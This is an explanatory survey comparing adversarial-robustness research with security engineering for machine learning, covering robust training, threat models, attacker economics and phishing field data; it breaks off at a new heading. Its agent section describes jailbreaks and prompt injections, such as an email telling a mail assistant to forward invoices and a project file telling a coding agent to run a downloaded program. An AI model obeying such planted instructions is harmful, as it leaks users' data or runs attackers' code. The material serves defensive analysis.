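# Adversarial robustness research and security engineering for machine learning

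## The two fields and the questions they ask

Adversarial robustness researchers study how learned models behave on inputs chosen to make them fail, and how to make them fail less. Security engineers design and maintain whole systems so that they serve their purpose while someone tries to subvert them. Security engineering is decades older, and most of the systems it deals with contain no learned component. The two fields overlap wherever a system relies on a model's output and someone gains when that output is wrong. Examples range from early spam and malware filters to recent language-model assistants that read email and run commands.

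In a company's phishing filter, a model scores each incoming email, and the mail server quarantines those that score above a threshold. The attacker wants an employee to follow a link and type a password into a fake login page. A robustness researcher would study the model on its own and ask how many of the phishing emails it now catches would get through if reworded, how to find the most damaging rewording, and how to train a model that resists it. A security engineer would ask what the attacker gains once one message gets through. A filter that misses one phishing email in fifty may be good enough if staff log in with a hardware key, because a stolen password may then be worth little, but missing even one in ten thousand may be too many if a password alone opens the payroll system.

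The engineer would also want to know how much effort each attempt takes, which is often very little. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of attacks on learning systems, describes phishing kits, which automatically break into vulnerable legitimate websites and hide phishing pages inside them. With these kits, people with no particular skill can run attacks at scale.

### The worst permitted input

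Researchers use the term "adversarial example" in two senses. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, take the broad one: any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Much of the literature means something narrower, a slightly altered copy of an input that the model handles correctly. A phishing email composed from nothing is an adversarial example only in the broad sense. The narrow sense has one great convenience, which is that it turns easily into mathematics. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the task of training a robust model as

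$$\min_{\theta}\;\underset{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}{\mathbb{E}}\;\Big[\,\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an input, such as the pixel values of an image, $y$ is its correct label, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution they come from. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $\mathcal{D}$. $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss $L$ measures how badly the model does on one input. It is near zero when the model puts almost all its confidence in the right label, and large when the model is confidently wrong. $\delta$ is a change to the input, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the attacker can make. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, $\mathcal{S}$ contains every change that moves each pixel up or down by at most a fixed small amount.

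Without $\delta$, this is ordinary training, which picks the parameters that minimize the average loss. The inner maximum adds an attack, which finds the permitted change to each input that raises the loss most. Training then picks the parameters that minimize the average of these worst-case losses. An exact solution to the inner problem isn't guaranteed for a neural network, so Mądry's team approximates it. They start at a random point inside $\mathcal{S}$, repeatedly nudge the input in a direction that raises the loss, and pull it back whenever it leaves $\mathcal{S}$. Then they update $\theta$ on the altered input as though it were a normal training example.

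The formula is attractive because it provides a guarantee by definition. If the loss stays small for every $\delta$ in $\mathcal{S}$, no permitted attack succeeds. The guarantee does not cover changes outside $\mathcal{S}$, and critics doubt that many real attackers would stay inside the usual choices of $\mathcal{S}$.

Robust accuracy, the field's standard score, follows from the same expression. Replace $L$ with the simplest loss there is, 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The inner maximum then equals 1 exactly when at least one permitted change leaves the model with a wrong label. The average is therefore the share of inputs on which the attacker can win, and

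$$\text{robust accuracy} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} \mathbb{1}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta)\neq y\big)\right]$$

where $f_\theta(x)$ is the label that the model gives to $x$, and $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose a filter labels 970 of 1,000 test emails correctly, and that for 400 of those 970 some permitted edit flips the verdict. Its accuracy is 97% and its robust accuracy is 57%. Leaving the email alone is a permitted change too, so robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy, and a larger $\mathcal{S}$ can only lower it.

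Published values of this score depend on a search for the worst $\delta$, and a search that misses it makes the model look better than it is. Gilmer and colleagues add that computing the exact value for the usual sets is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. The score is also an average over the data, but an attacker who can choose which email to start from needs only one of the 430 on which the filter can be wrong.

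### Assets, policies and the cost of an attack

Security engineers start further back, by asking what is worth protecting. They call each such thing an asset. In the phishing case, the assets are the passwords, the payroll account and the archive of old mail. Engineers consider a specific attacker, with an aim and a budget. A security policy states what the system must permit and forbid, for instance that only payroll staff may change the bank details on an employee's record. The trusted computing base consists of the parts of the system that must work correctly for the policy to hold. "Trusted" here means that everybody is exposed if the part fails, so engineers try to keep the trusted computing base small enough to check.

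A company whose only defence against phishing is a neural network filter has put that network into its trusted computing base. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons why this is awkward. A learned model solves a statistical task, so a defender who sees odd behaviour cannot easily tell an attack from an unfamiliar input. The model's workings are also hard to interpret, which makes them hard to control.

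In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out principles for protecting information in computer systems, three of which matter most for machine learning. Least privilege gives each component only the permissions its task needs. A phishing filter, for example, needs to read and quarantine mail but not send it. Complete mediation requires checking every request against the policy, with no way to bypass the check. Engineers call the component that does this a reference monitor. Work factor is the effort or money an attacker must spend to succeed, which the designer weighs against what the attacker stands to gain.

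Evtimov and colleagues, who examined deployed machine learning systems with millions of users, rely mostly on the concept of work factor, the effort an attack requires. They believe that perfect security is usually impossible and that the practical aim is to make an attack take more effort than it is worth. In their tests, adversaries seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even when they knew the software and the model thoroughly. A system that stops answering after several suspicious inputs therefore makes an attack take more effort, even if the model itself is no better.

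A filter with higher robust accuracy can have a lower work factor. If attempts are free and unlimited, an attacker who starts from randomly chosen emails needs about ten of them on average to get past a filter with 90% robust accuracy. A filter with 50% robust accuracy that permanently blocks a sender after one bad message could well be more expensive to beat, if new sender addresses are not cheap.

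Xiong, Buffett and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development*, turn the engineer's outlook into a procedure for learning systems:

1. Understand the weaknesses inherent in the technique.
2. Write a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows, can do and can afford.
3. Identify the vulnerabilities and the routes by which an attacker could reach them.
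4. Design countermeasures.
5. Evaluate the security of the result systematically.

A robust accuracy figure would be one measurement within the fifth step.

### Two lines of descent

Research on fooling learned models began with spam. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer, each with costs and gains. Spammers had by then learned to insert innocent words and to break up incriminating ones with stray punctuation. In the game every such change has a price, and the prices add up to a total $W(x, x')$ for turning email $x$ into $x'$. Let $\Delta U$ be what the spammer gains when the filter passes a message it would otherwise have caught. The spammer looks for the cheapest $x'$ that gets through, and makes the change only if

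$$W(x, x') < \Delta U$$

A spammer alters only spam, incurs a penalty for each change, and won't edit a message so much that it no longer sells anything. The attacker in the robust training formula, by contrast, can make any change within $\mathcal{S}$ to any kind of input without penalty. Accounting for the penalty of each change is already close to the idea of work factor.

Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer knows the filter perfectly. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) called this unrealistic and studied an attacker who can only submit test messages and see the verdicts. They proved results for linear filters, which add up a weight for each word. If all word changes count equally, the attacker can find a message that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes, and the number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of words. The attacker does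 not need to work out whether the filter reacts to a given word at all, which can be intractable.

Marco Barreno and colleagues looked beyond spam to learning systems in general. Their taxonomy, as Xiong and colleagues summarise it, sorts attacks by whether they corrupt the training data or only the inputs to a trained model, whether they let bad items through or overwhelm operators with false alarms, and whether they target one instance or a wide class.

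An early result made nonlinear classifiers seem harder to fool than they are. Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported in 2013 that their most aggressive attack on a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files succeeded for only 0.025% of the files. Biggio and Roli point out that this attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple for nonlinear ones. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) built a better one in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013 and which Šrndić and Laskov co-wrote. They computed how the detector's score responds to each feature of a file, then shifted the features step by step in the direction that lowers the score, and found the detectors easy to evade. They place their work in a tradition that had brought ideas from security engineering and cryptography into machine learning.

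The deep-learning line began in the same year with a different question. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) wanted to understand what image-recognition networks had learned. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network give an image a chosen wrong label. According to Biggio and Roli, they expected the background or the object to change visibly. The changes were almost invisible, and the search succeeded on every image tested. Random noise is far less effective. The network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly under noise so heavy that a person can hardly read them, but it got none of the adversarially altered digits right. A fair share of the altered images also fooled other networks, including ones trained on separate data.

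A very large literature followed, and according to Biggio and Roli it developed largely without drawing on the spam and malware work. Many papers dated the field from 2014, when the deep-learning results reached a wider audience, and rediscovered methods that earlier researchers already had. Their examples include attacks that use a substitute model trained to imitate the target, and iterative attacks that project each step back into the permitted set.

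They have a stake in this, since some of the neglected work is their own. But Gilmer and colleagues, who include Ian Goodfellow, a contributor to the 2013 paper with Szegedy and colleagues, repeat the observation. They cite the earlier review for it and did not check it themselves, so their agreement is more an admission from the deep-learning side than independent evidence. The deep-learning research did have earlier sources of its own. Mądry and colleagues trace their formula back through robust optimisation to the statistician Abraham Wald.

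### Reasons that have nothing to do with attackers

Szegedy and colleagues thought their finding mattered because it contradicted the common assumption that a network which labels an image correctly will give very similar images the same label. They also wanted to use adversarial examples to improve generalisation, meaning how well a model does on data it has not seen, rather than to defend a system. A small digit-recognition network trained on a constantly renewed supply of adversarial examples reached a test error below 1.2%, against 1.6% with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout, two standard methods against overfitting. This was a preliminary result on an easy dataset.

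*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, concluded more broadly that classifiers with excellent test scores may still not have learned the concepts that determine the right label. According to Gilmer and colleagues, researchers at that stage chose small perturbations as a toy problem because the problem was easy to score, and hoped that a solution would carry over to other problems. This largely explains why the field's standard score is only loosely related to security questions. Gilmer's group suggested that researchers present much of the defence work as a contribution to machine learning and drop the security claim.

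Theorists still study adversarial examples in their own right. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) introduces them with a picture of a panda that a network mislabels after a tiny change, without mentioning an attacker who would profit from the mistake.

### Language models and agents

Robustness researchers and security engineers both work on large language models. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as a convincing phishing email. The user is the attacker, and robustness researchers ask their usual question about the worst input, except that the input is now free text and doesn't have to resemble an existing example.

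In a prompt injection, the attacker places text in the model's input so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls the injection direct when the text goes into the user's own input, and indirect when it is in a web page or document that the model retrieves. In the indirect case, the user is a victim, and the attacker may never interact with the system directly.

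An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act, such as email, files or a browser. Kim and colleagues describe a structure in which a planner splits the user's task into steps and an actor carries them out. To update a file, for example, the actor calls one tool to read it, writes the new text, and calls another tool to save it. A deceived agent can issue a command, whereas a deceived classifier produces a wrong label and other software decides what to do with it. Jailbreaks also do more damage when the model can act. Kim and colleagues argue that defences for single components cannot secure such a system. They searched the leading security venues and the main machine learning conferences, and their survey covers 128 papers, with 51 attack methods and 60 defence methods.

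Suppose the company now replaces its phishing filter with an assistant that reads the inbox and answers routine mail. A stranger's email can contain an instruction to forward last month's invoices. A robustness researcher would measure how often the model follows the instruction when it has the most effective wording anyone can find. A security engineer would ask why a program that reads strangers' mail is allowed to forward invoices without anyone's approval.

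## How each field describes the attacker

Both fields describe the attacker in a threat model, but they write it differently, and the difference can change which defence looks best. A robustness researcher looking for the most damaging wording of an email first has to decide which wordings to allow. A security engineer worried about forwarded invoices has to decide who would want them and what that person could do.

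### A bounded change to a given input

Threat models in machine learning usually specify the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy, as Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues describe in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022). Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers used nearly the same threat model, which they call the standard rules. Under these rules, the attacker receives an input drawn at random from the data and can add any change $\delta$ up to a fixed size $\epsilon$. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, and a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the label the attacker chose.

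Researchers measure the size of the change with an $L_p$ norm. For an input made of $n$ numbers,

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad \mathcal{S} = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon\}$$

With $p=2$ this is ordinary straight-line distance. As $p$ grows, the largest single change dominates the sum, and the limit, $L_\infty$, is the size of that change. Mądry and colleagues used $L_\infty$ in the experiments described earlier. $L_0$, which isn't strictly a norm, counts how many of the numbers change at all.

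The choice of $p$ affects which changes an attacker may make. In a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with values between 0 and 1, changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an $L_\infty$ size of 0.1, an $L_2$ size of 2.8 and an $L_0$ size of 784. Turning one black pixel white gives a size of 1 in all three. An $L_\infty$ limit of 0.3 therefore permits the first change and forbids the second, while an $L_2$ limit of 2 does the opposite.

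Many papers also give the attacker white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model. Such an attacker can compute the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the input raise the loss fastest. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Under the standard rules, the defender fixes the model first and the attacker responds to it. Gilmer's group point out that an attacker who had to commit first would be much weaker, because the defender could collect samples of the attack and train on them.

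A small $L_p$ norm is a poor proxy for a change that people would not notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but for most images it is a large change in any $L_p$ norm. Two altered pictures can be the same $L_2$ distance from the original even though one looks almost perfect and the other badly damaged. Evtimov and colleagues add that it is unclear how the $L_p$ threat model applies to deployed vision models or to models in other domains.

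### From assets to ranked risks

A security engineer usually starts with a diagram of the system. For the mail assistant, the engineer first lists the assets: the invoices, the passwords in old messages, and the ability to send mail in the company's name. The engineer then lists the entry points, where outside data comes in, such as incoming messages, attachments and any web pages the assistant opens.

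Then the engineer draws the trust boundaries, which separate parts of the system with different privileges. A stranger's text crosses one when it enters the model's input. The model's request to forward a file crosses another when it reaches the mail server. The engineer also asks who would attack and why. A fraudster might want invoices in order to send customers false bank details, and a competitor might want the whole archive.

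STRIDE is a checklist for finding threats at each component or boundary. Engineers at Microsoft devised it in the late 1990s, and the name stands for six kinds of threat:

- Spoofing is pretending to be someone else, as when a stranger writes to the assistant as the finance director.
- Tampering is altering data or code, for example by planting instructions in a document that the assistant will read.
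- Repudiation is denying an action when no record can prove it. Without good logs, nobody can show whether an employee or the assistant sent a message.
- Information disclosure happens when the assistant forwards an invoice to an outsider.
- Denial of service could be a message that sends the assistant into an endless loop of replies.
- Elevation of privilege is gaining rights that one should not have, as when a stranger's email triggers a command that only staff may give.

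In the last step, the engineer ranks the threats by likelihood and damage. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) applies STRIDE to systems built on language models and scores each threat with CVSS, an industry scale for severity. The scores depend on the scenario. For example, an attack that makes a company pay its model provider to process useless text scores higher if the attacker needs no privileges than if the attacker needs high privileges.

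Engineers have no single agreed method. The *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, proposes documenting a threat model for every specification. W3C does not require a particular framework, as long as a group names the one it used and can explain the system, the threats and the responses. According to *Threat Trees*, an appendix on Adam Shostack's website, threat modelling is finished once the threat is found, and fixing the threat is a matter of good engineering.

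A threat model in security engineering depends heavily on who writes it, and two careful engineers could rank the same risks differently. An $L_p$ threat model leaves much less to judgement. Two laboratories that use the same data, norm and $\epsilon$ are trying to measure the same quantity, which helps explain why so many papers could build on one another.

### Gilmer's five action spaces

Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers would obey the standard rules. They sorted attackers by action space, meaning the inputs an attacker is free to submit.

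| Action space | What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input with changes that no person can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input with any changes that keep its content | A pirated video stream |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past both cameras and guards |
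| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain payload | Spam, or malware that still works |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

In the streaming example, a pirate shows a pay-per-view boxing match to people who haven't paid. An automated system compares streams with the copyrighted one and shuts down those that match. The pirate has to get past it with a video that people can still enjoy. The viewers want the pirate to succeed, so they put up with cropping, a wide border, or a camera pointed at a television. Pirates already use these tricks, which change the video far more than any $L_p$ limit meant to keep changes imperceptible would allow.

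In 2018, Gilmer's group looked for a product or service where an attacker would need to make an indistinguishable change to an input, and found no convincing example. Papers often mentioned a stop sign altered so subtly that only a self-driving car misreads it. But an attacker who wants a crash can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, without knowing anything about machine learning.

They also ran a small experiment on a digit-recognition model by Mądry and colleagues, which had withstood many attempts to break it within its $L_\infty$ limit of 0.3. When the attacker could change the background pixels in any way but not the digit, the model's robust accuracy was 0%. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the image at a random angle, needed a median of only six queries to cause an error.

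An attacker can even leave the input unchanged and submit ordinary examples until the model gets one wrong. Many defences against small perturbations increase the ordinary error rate, which makes this attack easier. Gilmer's group concluded that increasing robustness has "no clear relationship to security" unless the defender is certain about the attacker's constraints and abilities. The robustness score would measure something useful if a defender had good reason to think that attackers would stay within an $L_p$ limit.

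Ian Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, disagreed with part of this and said so in the same paper. In his view, the number of possible errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them reliably and use them against other models. He would choose between models by estimating how often an attacker is present. If that share is $q$, and the model's error rates without and with an attack are $e_0$ and $e_a$, the expected error is

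$$(1-q)\,e_0 + q\,e_a$$

In one cited comparison, a robustly trained image model was better than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time and followed the specified threat model. This gives the robustness score a practical use, but someone still has to estimate how often attackers will be present and what they will do.

### Assuming the worst

Researchers have good reason to model more than the attackers they can see today. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a defence has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. A company that tests its filter only against last year's phishing emails will learn little about how it will handle next year's. Apruzzese's team, who criticise much of this research, accept that nobody can rule out stronger attackers in future.

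White-box testing also has a precedent in cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains everything except the key. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, invoke this principle when they assume an attacker who knows the training data, the features, the algorithm and the model's parameters. They don't want a defence to depend on details that might leak.

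Both arguments support generous assumptions about what the attacker knows, but they do much less to justify the limit on what the attacker can do. Under the standard rules, an attacker may know every parameter of the model and still not be allowed to crop a picture. Gruss, in *Every Threat Model is Wrong*, points out that a threat model more pessimistic than reality is safe only as long as there is no adversary, because an adversary can attack the system in a way the threat model doesn't cover.

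The analogy with ciphers is also imperfect, because the owner of a leaked key can replace it and keep the cipher, but most classifiers have no small secret part that does the same job. Ling Huang and colleagues, whom Gilmer's group quote, advise designers to assume that they can keep little secret, but warn that assuming an all-knowing attacker can make the analysis too pessimistic. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because those attackers are more common.

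Secrecy seems fairly realistic for intrusion detectors, which look for signs of attack in network traffic. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that outsiders can't see such a model's gradients and that operators don't design the system for outsiders to query. On this view, most defences against gradient attacks add a heavy burden there and achieve little. But *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who works without gradients by trying random changes, keeping the best and repeating. This attacker still needs some way to see how the detector, or a copy of it, responds.

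Security engineers also struggle to make threat models realistic. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (Allodi and Etalle, 2017) complains that threat models in conventional security typically consider every possible way into a system.

### How much access outsiders have

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work on AI in industry to find out how often the assumptions in research papers hold. They ran the survey between April and July 2023 and presented the results at a leading security conference in 2024. They recruited respondents through personal contacts, social media and professional groups, and excluded people who only used products such as ChatGPT. About half had models in production.

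Only 4.1% of respondents reported that outsiders had both the model and the ability to submit inputs, which is what a white-box evasion attack requires. Dropping the requirement for model access raised the share to 34.6%. The most common arrangement, at 32.8%, let outsiders submit inputs and see the outputs but nothing more. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access to data, model or outputs.

Black-box attacks also need queries. Grosse's team compared the query limits that practitioners reported with the minimum number of queries that published evasion attacks needed.

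| Queries | Published black-box evasion attacks needing this many | Practitioners allowing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 0 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | – | 15.6% |

Most of the attacks need a number of queries in a range that few practitioners chose. They can still be useful, since an attack that needs 500 queries also works where queries are unlimited. In total, 28.9% of respondents allowed at least 100 queries. Papers on poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data, showed a similar mismatch. In 13 of 16 such papers, the assumed attacker could alter 10 to 30% of the data, but survey respondents usually got either a large part of their data from public sources or none.

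Grosse and colleagues conclude that all the attacks they examined are possible in practice, and that research often overestimates what attackers can access. The survey supports this, but its answers are self-reported, respondents came mostly from Europe and North America, and 19.1% did not answer the question about queries. Real access may also be wider than reported, because practitioners can report only the routes they know about. Nearly half of the respondents (48.1%) said they fine-tune models made by third parties. An attacker who can download the same original model can practise on something close to the target, even without access to the fine-tuned version.

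An attacker who can submit inputs does not always get useful feedback. Apruzzese's team describe Facebook's defences against spam, where a blocked spammer usually can't tell which of four layers was responsible, and the same post can draw different responses at different times.

### Changing the numbers and changing the thing itself

Before a phishing detector classifies a web page, software usually turns the page into a list of numbers called features. These might include the length of the address, the number of links to other sites, and whether the page has a password field. Pierazzi and colleagues call the set of possible pages or programs the problem space, $\mathcal{Z}$, and the set of possible feature lists the feature space, $\mathcal{X}$. A function $\varphi$ turns a page or program $z$ into its features $x = \varphi(z)$.

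An attack in the feature space looks for a change $\delta$ such that the model mislabels $x+\delta$. The attacker then needs a real page with those features, which may not exist. Setting "has a password field" to zero could lower the phishing score, but a fake login page without that field would not collect passwords. This problem hardly arises with images, because the pixels are the features and an attacker can set each one independently.

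A real attack has to satisfy four conditions. The attacker must build it from the transformations available, such as adding code but not removing it. The altered object must keep its function, which Pierazzi's team check with automated tests because no general procedure can decide whether two programs do the same thing. It has to look plausible to a person who inspects it, and it has to survive preprocessing, such as a tool that strips out unused code. Meeting these conditions usually alters other features as well. If $\mathbf{T}$ is the sequence of transformations, the result is

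$$\varphi(\mathbf{T}(z)) = x + \delta + \eta$$

where $\eta$ stands for the side effects. A function added to an app may need new parameters and libraries, for instance, and those can push the score either way.

Pierazzi et al. prove that a working attack exists only if there is a feature-space attack that respects the real limits on the features. They also prove that such a feature-space attack is sufficient if the attacker can turn every permitted feature change into a real object. Without that ability, a feature-space test may report an attack that nobody can build. The test can also miss a real attack if its limits are too narrow, as a small $L_p$ limit often is, because one edit to a program can change many features at once.

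They then built such an attack on Android malware detectors, using a dataset of 170,000 apps. Their program cut working pieces of code out of harmless apps and transplanted them into malicious ones. It took only a few minutes per app on average, and it evaded both DREBIN, a well-known detector, and a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. The attacker had white-box access, so the result is little evidence of what outsiders could do. But it shows that having to produce a working program was not much of an obstacle.

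### When an attack pays

Apruzzese and colleagues want threat models to cover the whole system and to include costs. They judge a defence by how far it raises the attacker's work factor. An attack is worth launching only if

$$p \cdot G > C$$

where $p$ is the probability of success, $G$ is the gain and $C$ is the cost, including the attacker's own labour. The spam game of Dalvi and colleagues needed no $p$, because its spammer knew the filter perfectly. Defenders have a similar calculation to make. As Grosse's team put it, a defence is worth its price only if it costs less than the damage from the attack, weighted by how likely that damage is.

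Researchers usually measure the resources an attack needs by the number of queries, and they seldom count human labour. Apruzzese's team examined 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and 27% of them did not mention economics. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none of those figures included human work.

Query count can be a misleading measure of an attacker's effort, as a 2021 contest showed. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but got past seven detectors. Four teams managed all seventy evasions. The winners made 320 queries and the third-placed contestant made 608, so by query count the winners' attack took less effort. But the winners were two specialists who finished on day 42, while the third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on day 12. The winners spent part of that time waiting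 to see how their rivals did, so the 42 days overstate their effort. Even so, few criminals would spend weeks of expert time to save 288 queries. Apruzzese's team found the same preference for easy methods in the logs of a commercial phishing detector, where attackers relied on tricks such as blurred logos.

An attacker's labour costs can change quickly. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) values an hour of the attacker's time at $100 and considers a campaign against 112 people. When software researches each victim, a personalised campaign takes the attacker about as little time as a generic one.

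*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) applies the idea of cost to the features a detector uses. If one low-effort change can disguise many phishing sites, switching to a better classifier helps little. The detector should rely on features that take more effort to fake than attackers can manage, even if it then performs worse on ordinary data. The paper measures cost in relative units of effort, so it can't be compared directly with a criminal's income.

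### One phishing filter, described twice

Suppose the company with the phishing filter can afford either to retrain the filter on adversarially reworded emails or to issue hardware keys for the payroll system, but not both. The numbers in this example are invented.

A robustness researcher draws phishing emails at random from a test set and lets a white-box attacker replace up to five words in each, which is an $L_0$ limit of 5. The current filter catches 40% of the altered emails, and the retrained filter catches 70%. Hardware keys don't affect this score, so the researcher recommends retraining.

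A security engineer describes a fraudster who wants a payroll password to redirect salaries. The fraudster can't see the model but can write any email. Each attempt requires four hours of work at $50 an hour and $50 for a domain name and hosting.

| Invented figures | Present filter | Retrained filter | Present filter and hardware keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy, up to five words changed | 40% | 70% | 40% |
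| Chance that a newly written email gets through | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Chance that an employee then gives up a password | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Value of the password to the fraudster | $10,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Expected gain, $p \cdot G$ | $1,000 | $800 | $100 |
| Cost, $C$ | $250 | $250 | $250 |
| Does the attack pay? | Yes | Yes | No |

Retraining helps only a little, because a fraudster who writes a new email has no reason to stay within five words of an old one. Filtering alone would make the attack unprofitable only if it stopped more than 87.5% of newly written emails. With hardware keys, the password opens only the archive of old mail and the fraudster loses money on each attempt, so the engineer recommends the keys.

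This recommendation could change if the guesses behind it are wrong. If a language model cuts the fraudster's work from four hours to fifteen minutes, an attempt costs $62.50 and is profitable again despite the keys. The company would then need both the keys and a filter that stops more than about 69% of newly written emails. The researcher's score would not change, because it doesn't depend on the fraudster's wages.

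### Threat models for agents

Most recent threat modelling for agents follows the security engineers' approach. The survey *SoK* (2026), short for "systematization of knowledge", gives the example of an agent that helps programmers. An attacker adds a line to a project's description file telling the agent to download and run a program. The agent reads the file, includes the instruction in its plan and runs the program.

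*SoK* treats the language model as an untrusted generator of code, so other software must validate its output before anything runs. Web pages, emails and tool outputs are also untrusted. The trusted computing base includes the sandboxes that isolate programs, password storage, the index of the company's own documents, the model's weights and its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). The weights are included because an attacker who alters them can undermine the whole system, but the model's output remains untrusted because an attacker can also deceive a model whose weights are intact.

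Several groups have adapted STRIDE. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) applies it to a common standard for connecting language models to tools and data. The analysis covers five components: the application the user runs, the model, the server that offers the tools, the external data stores, and the server that grants permissions.

*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) examines the software that runs agents on a user's own machine. For each threat, it records which boundary the attacker's data crosses, what privileged operation lies beyond it, and which component handles the crossing. It divides tampering into two categories, depending on whether hostile data enters through the component that assembles the model's prompt or through the components that launch tools and load new skills. A single entry for tampering would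 hide the fact that a check in one place does not protect the other.

*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) describes a healthcare system with eight trust boundaries. The system faces conventional attacks on infrastructure, attacks on the underlying models, and conversational attacks such as prompt injection. The analysis treats data that crosses a boundary as a possible attack path and data that moves within a boundary as safe. That assumption is hard to defend for the model itself, because a single input can contain both a doctor's request and a stranger's text. To rank such a threat, an engineer also needs to know how often the model follows the stranger's instructions, and STRIDE provides no way to measure that.

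## What attackers of deployed systems have been observed to do

A threat model contains guesses about what attackers will do, and field data can test them. The best data for classifiers come from phishing, and the best for language models come from instructions that people have hidden in web pages.

### One month of phishing pages

In July 2022, researchers met at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, to discuss the security of machine learning. Several participants from industry said that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese and colleagues, most of whom were there, decided to check whether this was true.

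A search of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI systems, found no incident that stemmed from an adversarial example or a gradient computation. This is weak evidence that attackers don't use these methods, because an incident enters the database only if somebody notices it, works out the cause and makes it public. Few people would do that for a phishing page that got past a filter.

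The team then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 samples, and human experts had to sort them. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The team looked closely at a small part of the rest and published screenshots of 100 evasive pages. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024), which later reused these pages, reports that the phishers had, for example, blurred logos or added patterns to the background. Such techniques are decades old, and a phisher can use them without knowing anything about the model.

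The sample probably leaves out the most successful attacks. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial detector that compares each page with stored pages of well-known brands and computes its confidence that the page imitates one of them. The system treats high-confidence pages as phishing and low-confidence pages as harmless, and sends only the pages in between to a human analyst. The samples from July 2022 were also close to the boundary. An attacker who used gradients well would push the confidence into the low range, where no analyst would review the page.

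The sample is also small. If the team had drawn 100 pages at random and found no trace of gradients in any of them, up to about 3% of all such pages could still have come from gradient attacks, at 95% confidence, because $0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$. A screenshot shows what the attacker changed, but not how the attacker chose the change. Apruzzese's team end their slides by answering "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

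The 2021 MLSEC phishing contest described earlier somewhat supports the practitioners' view. The winners and the third-placed contestant relied only on their expertise, so experts could do very well without an attack algorithm. But the contestants had weeks to work and no victims to convince, so their behaviour is only a rough guide to what criminals do.

### Whether people fall for evasive pages

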